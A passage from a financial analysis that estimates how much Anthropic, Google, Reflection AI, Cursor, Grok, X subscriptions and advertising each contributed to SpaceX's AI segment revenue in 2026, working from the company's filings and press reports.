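SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1 that the agreements were ordinary business and that the company did not substantially depend on them. They said that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could use the capacity for its own models, or it "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier AI compute was scarce. They also argued that a contract either side could end on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

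SpaceX has a reasonable case under the wording of the rule. The rule's example of substantial dependence is a continuing contract to sell the major part of a company's products or services. Customer B supplied about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, a large share but not the major part. Even if SpaceX reached its revenue target in December, Anthropic's full fee would be about 37% of that month's revenue. The share is above half only within the Super Intelligence segment, and the company that sold shares was SpaceX as a whole.

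The argument SpaceX's lawyers made about notice is weaker. A customer's freedom to leave shows that the revenue is insecure, but a company can still depend heavily on insecure revenue. The short exit the lawyers relied on was also further away in October than when they wrote the letter. The two companies were by then bound to each other until at least the following spring, at up to two and a half times the June fee.

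SpaceX has still not published the amended terms. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten current reports, which are filings that announce major events, between SpaceX's prospectus and the end of October. Only one, on the purchase of Cursor, used the item for new or amended material contracts. SpaceX's shareholders therefore learned the current price and exit dates of its largest known contract from Anthropic's prospectus.

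### How much SpaceX depends on Anthropic

The segment's operating profit shows its dependence on Customer B better than the revenue share does. Without that customer's $5.03 billion, the third-quarter profit of $431 million would have been a loss of up to $4.6 billion. Leaving the chips idle would have reduced SpaceX's electricity costs somewhat, but few of its other costs.

That comparison assumes that nobody else would have rented the chips, which is too pessimistic while compute is scarce. But the lease has grown much larger since SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily redeploy the capacity. Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month, more than three times Google's full fee. Few AI developers could rent that much capacity, so SpaceX would probably have to divide it among several tenants, and some of it could sit idle until SpaceX found them.

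There is little sign that Anthropic will be unable to pay. Nolan reported that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But Anthropic has a strong reason to look for cheaper compute. Three months at the full SpaceX fee come to $9.3 billion, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

Anthropic is already arranging replacements for its SpaceX lease. As of early November, it had commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Much of this is for Anthropic Direct, its name for dedicated data centers filled with leased chips. Cape Fear Advisors assumed that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX lease first, because it costs more per month than any other commitment the company has named and is the only one that either party can cancel on 90 days' notice.

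That order seems a fair guess, but spring 2027 may be too early. The chipmaker AMD is due to supply the first of two planned gigawatts in the first half of 2027, and the data center operator TeraWulf is not due to supply its roughly 400 megawatts until late in the year. About $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or carry termination rights, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. Suppliers may also run late. Nscale, a neocloud, still has to obtain financing for its part, and the commitment to Lambda, another neocloud, shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its facility.

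If Anthropic's sales keep rising by nearly half each quarter, it may need the new data centers in addition to SpaceX's. If growth slows again, as it did between the second and third quarters, Anthropic would have the most reason to cut its most expensive capacity. The most likely outcome next spring is probably a negotiation in which Anthropic uses its right to leave to seek a lower price or drop one of the agreements.

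SpaceX's assurance that it could find other tenants would be least reliable if Anthropic left, because Anthropic is most likely to leave once computing capacity has become cheaper and easier to find. Other tenants would then have less reason to pay SpaceX's current prices.

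## Google and the smaller compute customers

Google has SpaceX's second-largest published compute lease, at $920 million a month, but it contributed at most about $1.4 billion to third-quarter revenue and probably less than $1 billion. Its full fee didn't start until October 1. Reflection AI, a startup that builds AI models, is a smaller tenant that has published its terms, and it could have added up to $450 million.

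SpaceX has not reported what either company paid. These limits are calculations from the totals it filed and the published contract terms.

### What Google agreed to buy

Google and SpaceX signed the agreement on June 5, 2026, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading. SpaceX disclosed it the same day in a free writing prospectus, a supplement that a company can publish while it is selling shares. Google pays the full fee for 33 months, from October 2026 through June 2029. Cape Fear Advisors put the total for those months at about $30.4 billion.

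Google gets access to about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus CPUs, memory and related components, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). SpaceX was to deliver this capacity in stages through September, at a reduced fee.

If SpaceX missed both the September 30 deadline and the grace period, Google could leave, or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less, as Virginia Business reported. With 99,000 GPUs instead of 110,000, for example, the monthly fee would fall to $828 million. Neither company can give the usual 90 days' notice until 2026 is over, so the earliest either could leave that way is around the start of April 2027.

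SpaceX had brought its first Colossus II cluster online in 91 days, and Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that at the same pace, work begun in June would finish in September. Ninety-one days from the signing was September 4, which left less than four weeks to spare in the schedule.

SpaceX seems to have built enough capacity for 110,000 of the newest chips. Its total capacity rose by 0.3 gigawatts during the third quarter, and that many chips at Colossus II use about 0.22 gigawatts. But Anthropic was also due more capacity, and SpaceX has not disclosed which customers got the new machines.

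Later press reports suggest that the lease went ahead. Gerut listed Google among SpaceX's compute customers on October 20, and Stanciuc wrote on October 29 that Google was paying about $920 million a month. Neither reporter confirmed that SpaceX had delivered every chip on time, and Stanciuc's figure may simply be the contract price.

### Why Google rents, and at what price

Google leases computing power from SpaceX even though it designs its own AI chips and runs a large cloud business that rents computing power to others. The Next Web reported that Google described the lease as bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. Bridge capacity is a temporary supply that covers a shortage until a company's own machines are ready.

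Anthropic gave much the same reason for its own short-term leases. The explanation is easy to believe for Google, because a company with its own chips and data centers has little other reason to rent from a competitor. It also suggests Google may not want the capacity for the full 33 months.

Google agreed to pay much more per chip than Anthropic had a month earlier. Root's *Inside Alphabet's Massive $920 Million Monthly AI Deal With SpaceX* put the monthly price per GPU at about $8,400 for Google, or roughly $11.50 an hour, and $3,800 for Anthropic under its original terms. Root concluded that the price of AI computing seemed to be rising, which fits Johnsen's claim that SpaceX was getting better terms with each agreement.

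Some of the difference probably comes from the hardware. Anthropic's lease included all of Colossus 1, whose first cluster used H100 chips. These are older and less powerful than the chips at Colossus II. SpaceX has not disclosed which chips Google rents, but a cluster due in September 2026 would normally have newer ones.

Comparing prices per megawatt removes part of this difference, since newer chips draw more power. If Google has the newest chips at Colossus II, it pays about $4.2 million a month per megawatt. Anthropic's original 325,000 chips would have used between 420 and 650 megawatts, depending on the mix, which puts its price between $1.9 million and $3.0 million a month per megawatt. Google's price is still at least 40% higher. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so better hardware may explain some of the remaining gap, but a real rise in prices between May and June seems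 likely.

### How much Google can have contributed

Fortune calculated that the original Anthropic and Google contracts could together bring in about $26 billion, which is a year of both full fees. SpaceX's filed totals show that Google cannot have paid $2.76 billion, a quarter of its full annual fee, in the third quarter.

| Limit | Calculation | Most that Google can have paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
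| Full fee for three months | 3 × $920 million | $2.76 billion |
| Solutions and infrastructure revenue without Customer B | $7.02 billion − $5.03 billion | $1.99 billion |
| Threshold for disclosing a large customer | 10% of $14.575 billion | $1.46 billion |
| The $1.99 billion without the second quarter's other revenue | $1.99 billion − $0.59 billion | about $1.40 billion |
| The same, if Reflection AI paid its full fee | $1.40 billion − $0.45 billion | about $0.95 billion |

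Subtracting Customer B's 34.5% of company revenue from Super Intelligence revenue leaves $1.99 billion for Google, the smaller tenants, Cursor, Grok and X subscriptions. That remainder would be larger if Customer B also bought something outside this revenue line, such as advertising on X.

The $1.46 billion limit holds whoever Customer B is. Only one other customer supplied more than 10% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. It supplied 16.6%, or about $2.42 billion, and 杨 noted that this figure may combine payments from several government agencies. If Google is neither of these customers, it supplied less than 10% of revenue, or less than $1.46 billion.

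Google does not appear to be the 16.6% customer. That customer supplied $2.42 billion, and Google's rent can't have been that high because the whole remainder is only $1.99 billion. The same customer also supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, before Google had a lease. The US government is a better match, since it has bought launches and satellite services for years and accounting rules treat its agencies as one customer.

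Anything else that Google or its parent, Alphabet, bought from SpaceX would count toward the same 10% and so lower the limit on Google's rent.

In the second quarter, solutions and infrastructure brought in about $0.59 billion apart from the new cloud agreements, mostly from Grok and X subscriptions. The $1.40 billion limit also assumes that this revenue did not shrink in the third quarter. A decline is unlikely because SpaceX said adoption of Grok increased. The limit covers revenue from Google, the smaller tenants and Cursor, plus any growth in Grok and subscriptions. It could be off by about $50 million in either direction because SpaceX rounded its $1.6 billion figure for the new agreements.

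All of these limits are consistent with the contract's dates, because the third quarter fell entirely within Google's capacity ramp, when Google owed only the reduced fee. At the $1.40 billion limit, that fee would have averaged $467 million a month, about half the full amount.

The real figure must be lower, because the $1.40 billion also includes Cursor's sales. If Google's fee had risen in equal steps from nothing in June to $920 million in October, Google would have paid $230 million in July, $460 million in August and $690 million in September, or $1.38 billion in all. That would leave about $20 million for Reflection AI, Cursor and all growth in Grok and subscriptions, which is far too little given that SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor. Either most of Google's chips arrived late in the quarter, or the discount during the ramp was larger than the missing capacity alone would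 justify.

Second-quarter revenue also suggests a slow start. Customer B supplied all but about $80 million of that quarter's revenue from new cloud agreements. Google and the remaining new customers together paid at most about $130 million in June, even allowing for rounding.

The minimum Google could have paid is harder to estimate. SpaceX could have delivered nearly all the capacity in the last days of September and still met the deadline, in which case Google's third-quarter payments would have been close to zero. A few hundred million dollars is a reasonable guess, since the contract called for capacity to ramp up before October, but no filing or press report confirms it.

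### Reflection AI and the unnamed customers

Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, builds open models, which other people can download and run on their own machines. On June 22 it announced that it would pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for capacity at Colossus II, 杨 reported in *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

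*SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) put the contract's maximum value at $6.3 billion. That is 42 months of the full fee, so the contract nominally runs to the end of 2029, six months longer than Google's.

Among the smaller tenants with published terms, only Reflection AI could have paid for the entire third quarter, because its access began on July 1. The full fee for three months is $450 million, or 6% of the segment's revenue, but the actual amount may be lower. Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX inks data center deal with startup Reflection AI* reported that payments would reach about $1.8 billion a year once operations were at full scale, which suggests that payments under this lease also started lower.

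Reflection AI did not say how many chips it would rent. $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price, or about 39,000 at Anthropic's original price. SpaceX could supply either number from its existing data centers, so it would not have needed to finish a new cluster before Reflection AI could start.

Reflection AI's rent may be less secure than Google's because the company is still raising money to operate. 杨 reported that it was negotiating to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion. The $2.5 billion would cover about 17 months of its SpaceX lease if Reflection AI spent it on nothing else.

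As Constantin noted, Nvidia is an investor in Reflection AI and also makes the chips that SpaceX buys and Reflection AI rents. Some of Nvidia's investment could therefore pass through Reflection AI to SpaceX and then back to Nvidia as payment for more chips. Moffett's worry about AI companies depending on each other's spending applies more directly to this lease than to Google's, because Google can pay from the profits of its other businesses.

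Reflection AI's lease also makes the match between SpaceX's $14.1 billion of contracted sales and the fees that Anthropic and Google could not avoid close rather than exact. Reflection AI signed in the second quarter too, and including the $450 million in fees for its notice period makes the calculated total about 3% too high.

ICTbusiness named the same three companies as compute customers when SpaceX reported its second-quarter results, and noted that SpaceX had yet to recognize some of the recurring revenue from its contracts. Google had barely begun paying that quarter and Reflection AI had not started, which is consistent with the unrecognized revenue.

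SpaceX may have other compute customers. On the August earnings call, the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, named Google and Anthropic and spoke of deepening partnerships across "a broader set of customers", but she didn't name the others (SpaceX, 2026). Any payments they made in the third quarter must be part of the same $1.40 billion.

| Customer | Status | Full monthly fee | Start of payments | Possible third-quarter revenue |
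| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Signed June 5 | $920 million | Reduced fee through September, full fee from October | Up to about $1.40 billion |
| Reflection AI | Signed, announced June 22 | $150 million | July | Up to $450 million |
| Unnamed buyers in the $6.7 billion of agreements | Signed by August 4 | About $1.1 billion on average | October | None |
| Any other tenants | Not named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

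Google and Reflection AI can't both have paid the maximum in the table, because together that would exceed $1.40 billion.

SpaceX has signed the $6.7 billion of agreements, though it has not named the buyers and some of the agreements may be with Anthropic. Johnsen's statement in October that many customers were still asking for capacity is much weaker evidence of future revenue. Those customers may not agree on a price, and SpaceX earns nothing until it has signed a contract and delivered the capacity.

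### What Google's full fee would add

If SpaceX delivered all 110,000 GPUs on time, Google will pay $2.76 billion in the fourth quarter, at least $1.3 billion more than in the third. If Google paid only a few hundred million dollars in the third quarter, the increase is well over $2 billion.

Anthropic's existing agreements could add about $3 billion over the same period. Together, the two increases would raise the segment's quarterly revenue from $7.56 billion to at least $12 billion, even without new customers or further growth at Cursor or Grok. The estimate depends on SpaceX delivering to both tenants on schedule.

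Google should pay another $2.76 billion in the first quarter of 2027, since it can't complete an ordinary exit before that quarter ends. SpaceX could first lose the income in the second quarter. Anthropic's first exit dates fall in early April and at the end of May, so SpaceX's two largest known tenants could leave within about two months of each other. Their combined full fees are about $4 billion a month. SpaceX could probably find new tenants for Google's 110,000 GPUs fairly easily while computing power is scarce, but that would be much harder if it also had to replace Anthropic.

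Investors may have to wait until the spring of 2027 for a filing that shows what Google pays. SpaceX's next report covers all of 2026, so the 10% threshold for disclosing a customer's share will apply to full-year revenue. SpaceX had revenue of about $27.1 billion in the first nine months, so the threshold would be about $4.2 billion even if fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's. Google's payments for the year will probably fall short of that. In the first quarter of 2027, Google's payments of $2.76 billion would exceed 10% of SpaceX's revenue if that revenue stayed below $27.6 billion. SpaceX would then have to disclose Google's share, but not its name.

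## Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX bought

Cursor probably added between $340 million and $670 million to the Super Intelligence segment's third-quarter revenue, or roughly 5% to 9% of the total. This estimate is based on revenue figures that the press reported before the acquisition. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase on August 14, 2026, so the segment's revenue includes Cursor's sales for only the last 48 days of the quarter.

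### What Cursor sells and who pays for it

Cursor is a program in which software developers write code with the help of AI. Four MIT graduates founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022 and began by trying to improve on Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Early versions of Cursor suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. It now also offers agents, which take a task described in plain language and write, edit and review the code themselves. Developers can run these agents in the editor, from a command line or on remote servers.

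Customers pay for a subscription that includes some AI use, and heavy users pay extra. Revenue therefore depends on both the number of subscribers and how much they use the AI. In 2025, individual plans cost $20 to $200 a month, and team plans cost $40 a month per person. Large companies negotiate their own contracts.

Most of Cursor's revenue comes from businesses. Reuters reported in June that Cursor had about $2.6 billion of annualized revenue from business customers (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Capital Brief noted that Bloomberg had put the whole company's annualized revenue at $3 billion in late April. The figures are from different months, but they suggest that individual subscribers bring in a fairly small share.

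鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of the company's history, reported that Cursor passed $1 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2025, after growing tenfold in under a year. Its customers by then included 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some investors expected its annualized revenue to exceed $7 billion by the end of 2026.

### From an option to a purchase

SpaceX and Cursor signed two agreements on April 19, 2026, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*. In one, SpaceX bought an exclusive option to acquire Cursor. Under the other, SpaceX supplied computing capacity and the two companies trained AI models together before SpaceX exercised the option.

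The option let SpaceX buy Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. If SpaceX decided not to buy, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, which SpaceX's prospectus lists as a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion deferred fee for services.

PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) described the arrangement as a bet on the joint training work, in which SpaceX would buy Cursor if the resulting model showed promise and walk away if it did not. Cursor was reportedly already raising money at a $50 billion valuation, and PitchBook treated the other $10 billion of the $60 billion price as a premium for risk. But once the option was signed, walking away would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, so buying Cursor cost only $50 billion more than not buying it, about what other investors apparently thought the company was worth.

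SpaceX expected Cursor to provide training data and a place to sell its own models to businesses through Cursor's editor. Coding produces good training data because a computer can quickly check whether a program works, and Cursor sees how developers correct the AI's attempts. Benzinga noted that some shareholders who worked for Cursor had signed agreements before the merger. Buyers commonly use such agreements to make part of key employees' payout depend on staying, so SpaceX probably wanted the engineers as much as the product.

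SpaceX announced the merger agreement on June 16, four days after its shares began trading. Capital Brief reported that SpaceX would have owed $10 billion if the deal had collapsed in certain circumstances, or $4 billion if antitrust objections had stopped it.

The merger took effect on August 14. SpaceX paid with new shares and used cash only in place of fractions of a share. The companies had fixed the price in dollars, so the number of shares depended on SpaceX's average closing price over the previous seven trading days. Nordqvist listed what Cursor's owners and staff received:

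| What they received | Number |
| --- | --- |
| SpaceX shares for Cursor's common and preferred stock | 389.3 million |
| SpaceX shares for staff awards that had already vested, before tax | 1.8 million |
| Replacement awards that had not yet vested | about 29.1 million |
| Replacement stock options | about 44.4 million |

The first two rows equal about 3% of SpaceX's shares and account for at least $50 billion of the $60 billion price. The rest is in awards and options. SpaceX will have to record part of the value of the unvested awards as a staff cost while the employees earn them, which will reduce its profit but not its revenue.

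The purchase therefore used almost none of the cash SpaceX needs for data centers. It also brought in cash, since Anysphere had $2.7 billion at the end of January.

### How much Cursor added to the quarter

SpaceX's third-quarter accounts include Cursor's sales from August 14 to September 30, which is 48 of the quarter's 92 days (52%). 鲍 had mentioned July as the earliest likely closing date, about 30 days after the share sale. If the deal had closed on July 12, SpaceX would have counted 81 days of sales, almost 70% more.

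US accounting rules normally require a listed company that makes a large acquisition to report two revenue figures in the notes to its accounts. The first is the acquired company's revenue since the deal closed. The second, called pro forma revenue, is what the combined revenue would have been if the buyer had owned the acquired company since the start of the previous year. Investors can use pro forma revenue to separate growth from the effect of adding another company.

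Press coverage of the results, including Gerut's article, has not included either figure. The August announcement that the acquisition had closed did not include new revenue figures for Cursor, so the latest are those reported in the spring and early summer.

The calculation multiplies an annual revenue rate by 48/365:

| Annual revenue rate | Where the rate comes from | Estimated revenue over 48 days |
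| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.6 billion | Reuters in June, business customers only | $342 million |
| $2.7 billion | 鲍, whole company | $355 million |
| $3.0 billion | Bloomberg, whole company in late April | $395 million |
| about $5.1 billion | Growth in a straight line from $3 billion at the end of April to $7 billion at the end of December | about $670 million |

The lowest estimate leaves out individual subscribers and assumes no growth after June, so the true figure is probably higher unless many customers left. The highest assumes that Cursor was on course to meet the investors' forecast, which would have required adding $500 million to its annual rate every month. Cursor grew at roughly that pace in early 2026, when the rate rose from about $2 billion in February to $3 billion in late April, but few companies can sustain such growth against strong competitors.

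The most likely amount is perhaps $400 million to $550 million, which corresponds to an annual rate of $3.0 billion to $4.2 billion. But annualized figures are a rough guide to reported revenue. They are unaudited, and a company may calculate them from signed contracts or an unusually good month. When customers pay for a year in advance, the payment also counts as revenue only gradually, as Cursor provides the service.

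Every estimate in the table is well below the $1.99 billion of solutions and infrastructure revenue that did not come from Customer B. Even the highest estimate would account for only about 13% of the segment's growth since the second quarter.

Cursor will appear to grow quickly in the next report even if its sales rate does not change, because the fourth quarter will include its sales for all 92 days. At a constant $3 billion a year, its contribution would rise from $395 million to $756 million. About $360 million of the segment's growth between the two quarters would therefore come from counting more days of Cursor's sales.

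### Why Cursor's rent no longer counts

Before August 14, Cursor was an outside company using SpaceX's chips, and SpaceX could count any rent Cursor paid as revenue. After that date, the same payment only moved money from one part of SpaceX to another. A parent company removes such payments when it combines its subsidiaries' accounts. Otherwise, it could increase its reported revenue by having its divisions bill each other.

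Suppose that Cursor collected $250 million a month from developers and paid SpaceX $30 million a month for computing capacity. As a customer, Cursor would have added $30 million a month to SpaceX's revenue. As a subsidiary, it adds $250 million rather than $280 million, because the $30 million is removed from both SpaceX's income and Cursor's expenses when their accounts are combined.

The same rule applies to any money Cursor pays to offer Grok to its users. When a developer uses Grok in Cursor, SpaceX counts the developer's payment once, no matter how it divides the money internally.

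SpaceX probably lost very little revenue in this way. It leased computing capacity to Anthropic for money, but its agreement with Cursor looks more like an exchange. SpaceX provided the GPUs, and Nordqvist reported that Cursor contributed staff, datasets, prompts and code. The only large fee SpaceX described in its prospectus was one it would have paid to Cursor. Customer B also supplied nearly all of the second quarter's revenue from new cloud agreements, so any rent from Cursor must have been small.

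SpaceX still gives up revenue when Cursor uses its chips, because it can't rent those chips to anyone else. At Google's price of about $8,400 a month per GPU, setting aside 10,000 chips for Cursor would mean giving up about $250 million of rent per quarter. Whether that is a good use of the chips depends on how much better or cheaper Cursor's product becomes.

### What Cursor pays other AI companies

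Cursor lets developers use models from several companies, including some of SpaceX's competitors, and pays those companies according to how much its customers use their models. SpaceX subtracts these payments as a cost when it calculates profit. Its revenue from Cursor is the full amount that customers pay, as long as Cursor sells the service in its own name and sets the price. If Cursor instead passed orders on for a commission, only the commission would count as revenue.

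Cursor may have been losing money on each sale. 鲍 reported that its gross margin had remained negative, meaning that serving customers cost more than they paid. If a customer paid $100 and the models and servers cost $110, Cursor would add $100 to the segment's revenue and subtract $10 from its profit, before salaries and marketing. Cursor's finances may have improved by August, but its revenue is weak evidence that it helped produce the segment's $431 million operating profit.

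Anthropic was both an important supplier to Cursor and a serious competitor. 鲍 reported that, according to one Cursor employee, Cursor had early on accounted for about 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then released its own coding tool, Claude Code, which by February 2026 was earning about $2.5 billion a year, roughly $500 million more than Cursor. Many developers posted on social media that they were switching to Claude Code.

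In January, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff that the company had to develop its own models. Its Composer models started from Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor said it had done more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, which it released in May. But Cursor lacked the computing capacity to train larger models, which made SpaceX a useful partner.

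After the purchase, SpaceX and Anthropic became each other's customers. Anthropic rents SpaceX's data centers, and SpaceX, through Cursor, pays Anthropic for any Claude use by Cursor's customers. If SpaceX pays a fair price for a real service, it would normally record the two transactions separately, so Cursor's payments do not reduce the $5.0 billion of revenue from Customer B.

SpaceX can reduce those bills by persuading developers to use Composer or Grok instead. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's GPUs would allow it to offer "more capable models at lower cost". The switch could increase profit without adding revenue, since SpaceX would pay to run its own chips instead of paying competitors. It could reduce revenue at first if Cursor passed the savings on to customers who pay by use.

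Pushing developers toward SpaceX's models too quickly would be risky. Many customers presumably chose Cursor because they could use the best model for each task, whoever made it, and they can switch to Claude Code if that choice disappears. Competitors could also stop supplying models to Cursor, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, another coding startup, while Windsurf was in talks to be bought. Nordqvist noted that when the deal closed, SpaceX and Cursor had not said whether customers would keep the same access to competitors' models. Any loss of access would threaten the subscriptions SpaceX acquired in the $60 billion deal.

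## Grok, X subscriptions and advertising

Advertising on X brought in $538 million in the third quarter, according to SpaceX's filing. Grok, X's paid tiers and X's data probably brought in another $600 million to $700 million, judging by their growth up to June. Together, all four sources supplied about 15% or 16% of the Super Intelligence segment's revenue, down from nearly all of it a year earlier.

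### The products and their prices

The table gives US list prices from 2025, except the price of X's data, which is from 2023. Developers pay for Grok by the token, a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than a word.

| Product | Price | Revenue line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok subscriptions | $30 a month for SuperGrok, $300 for SuperGrok Heavy | Solutions and infrastructure |
| X Premium | $3, $8 or $40 a month, depending on the tier | Solutions and infrastructure |
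| Grok for developers and companies | $3 per million tokens sent to Grok 4, $15 per million tokens it produces | Solutions and infrastructure |
| Grok for the US government | Up to $200 million under a defense contract, 42 cents per agency under a civilian one | Solutions and infrastructure |
| Bulk access to X's posts | From $42,000 a month for the largest packages | Solutions and infrastructure |
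| Advertising on X | Mostly set by auction | Advertising |

SpaceX had about 6.3 million paid subscribers in March 2026, according to its prospectus. X Premium includes some use of Grok, and the more expensive tiers include more, so one payment often covers both products. Any split between Grok revenue and X revenue is therefore partly arbitrary.

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's analysis of the S-1, put subscription revenue at about $1 billion a year. That is about $13 a month for each of the 6.3 million subscribers, which would fit a customer base mostly on the $8 tier, with a minority paying $30 or more.

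The most expensive X tier, Premium+, also removes the ads. When a user upgrades to it, SpaceX loses some advertising revenue but gains more in solutions and infrastructure revenue. Kirkland (2026), in *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz*, noted that X was still promoting Premium+ and that SpaceX mentioned "an increase" in subscription revenue in its second-quarter report without giving the amount.

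The government contracts are small by this segment's standards. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave xAI, along with three competitors, a contract worth up to $200 million. Even if the department had spent the full amount within a year, xAI would have received only $50 million a quarter. The civilian agreement, which runs until March 2027, lets federal agencies use Grok for 42 cents each. At that price, the agreement is a way to win users and brings in almost no revenue.

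Twitter, now X, reported about $570 million of revenue from data licensing and other sources in 2021, its last full year as a listed company. In 2023, the category now called solutions and infrastructure brought in a total of $638 million, including subscriptions, so data licensing had probably shrunk. In 2025, X also barred developers from using its posts to train AI models, which rules out some of the most likely buyers. SpaceX itself may now be the heaviest user of the data. In its prospectus, it called X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. Like Cursor's use of SpaceX's chips, Grok's use of X's posts is internal and produces no revenue.

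### How fast subscriptions were growing

SpaceX's filings allow a rough estimate of solutions and infrastructure revenue excluding the new compute leases. The 2025 figures are segment revenue minus advertising revenue. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) gives segment revenue of $737 million for the second quarter of 2025, and Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) gives the advertising figures.

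| Period | Solutions and infrastructure without the new leases | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2025 | $284 million | Calculated |
| April–June 2025 | $311 million | Calculated |
| July–December 2025 | $381 million a quarter on average | Calculated |
| January–March 2026 | $475 million | Filed |
| April–June 2026 | about $594 million | Calculated |

The last figure could be off by about $50 million because SpaceX rounded its revenue from new leases to $1.6 billion. Even so, this part of the business grew by between 75% and 107% in a year.

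Subscriptions seem to have driven most of that growth. Digital Applied reported that subscription revenue rose by $365 million in 2025, when the whole line rose by $465 million. It reported a further rise in subscription revenue of $177 million for the first quarter of 2026. If that rise is measured from a year earlier, as is usual in filings, subscriptions account for all but $14 million of the line's growth in that quarter.

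Digital Applied is not fully reliable on the S-1. It reported that X's advertising revenue fell by roughly $100 million in 2025, but the prospectus figures show a rise of $116 million. Its subscription figures are more credible because they fit within the totals SpaceX filed.

### How much of the growth Grok can explain

SpaceX listed greater adoption of Grok as a reason for the segment's growth, after new cloud agreements and Cursor, but did not disclose how much revenue Grok contributed. Any estimate therefore depends on subtracting the other revenue streams from the segment's total.

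Solutions and infrastructure revenue rose by about $6.7 billion, from roughly $326 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $7,022 million a year later. The 2025 figure is the segment's total revenue of $813 million minus average quarterly advertising revenue of $487 million for the second half of that year.

Revenue outside the new leases rose by $119 million between the first and second quarters of 2026. If it rose by the same amount again, it reached about $713 million in the third quarter. That would be about $390 million more than a year earlier, or 6% of the line's growth. This increase would include all gains from Grok, X Premium and data licensing. If revenue stayed at the second-quarter level, the share would be 4%.

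The estimate of $713 million is compatible with what is known about the other customers. Subtracting it from the $1.99 billion that did not come from Customer B leaves about $1.28 billion. Cursor probably accounted for $400 million to $550 million of that, so Google, Reflection AI and any other compute tenants would have paid a combined $730 million to $880 million.

Grok, X subscriptions and data must account for well below 20% of the line's growth. Their share would be about 20%, on revenue of $1.65 billion, if Cursor brought in only $340 million, the low end of the estimates based on press reports, and the smaller compute tenants paid nothing. But Reflection AI's payments were due to begin in July, and Google was due to receive its chips by the end of September.

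Grok's revenue also started from a very low base. Global Dating Insights' *X Reports Q3 Revenue Growth as Advertising Recovers* repeats a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that X alone had revenue of $752 million in the third quarter of 2025. SpaceX later reported $813 million for the whole segment in a filing. The $61 million difference is a rough estimate of revenue from Grok products sold outside X. The true amount would be higher if X's $752 million included payments from xAI, which are removed when the two companies' accounts are combined. Even if those outside sales had grown fivefold in a year, the extra $244 million would be less than 4% of the increase in solutions and infrastructure revenue.

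SpaceX's statement is probably true but easy to misread. Grok could have gained many users and grown quickly as a product while adding little to a segment that gained $6.7 billion in a year. The order in SpaceX's statement also looks about right, since Cursor's likely contribution is at least as large as the estimated increase from Grok, X subscriptions and data combined. Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026), a summary of the October call, named the compute business and Starlink as the key growth drivers.

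There is some reason to expect that Grok's sales rose. SiliconANGLE reported that Grok 4.5, SpaceX's largest model, came out in July, so customers could use it for most of the quarter. SpaceX also said in its prospectus that Grok had matched the leading models within two years of its first release, based on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions. But a high score doesn't show that people will pay for a chatbot, and rival models have high scores too.

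Cory Johnson, chief market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, thinks SpaceX has computing capacity to rent out because Grok has not stood out in a very competitive market, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). The revenue figures are consistent with his view. If Grok had needed most of Colossus to serve paying customers, SpaceX could not have leased so much of it to Anthropic without building even faster.

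### Advertising before and after the takeover

Advertising is the only consumer business for which SpaceX files a separate figure, and it remains far smaller than it was under Twitter's previous owners. Twitter sold $4.5 billion of advertising in 2021, according to Techdirt, and $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022, the last quarter it reported before Musk took over that October. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX sold almost exactly half as much advertising as Twitter did in that quarter of 2022.

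Most of the decline in X's advertising revenue came soon after Musk bought the company. MediaPost's *X Reportedly Has First Major Revenue Hike Under Musk* put the loss at about half within a year of the purchase. Spending in X's ten largest advertising categories fell by an average of 71%, and the rates advertisers paid fell by 78%. In November 2023, Musk publicly swore at advertisers who were staying away. Revenue was $2,323 million in 2023, fell to $1,728 million in 2024, and recovered slightly to $1,844 million in 2025.

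The recovery then went into reverse for two quarters. Advertising fell 23% in the first quarter of 2026, from $444 million to $343 million, and 14% in the second, from $426 million to $367 million. (Kirkland gives a larger fall for the second quarter, $83 million instead of $59 million, but the smaller number follows from the figures Techdirt took from the 10-Q.)

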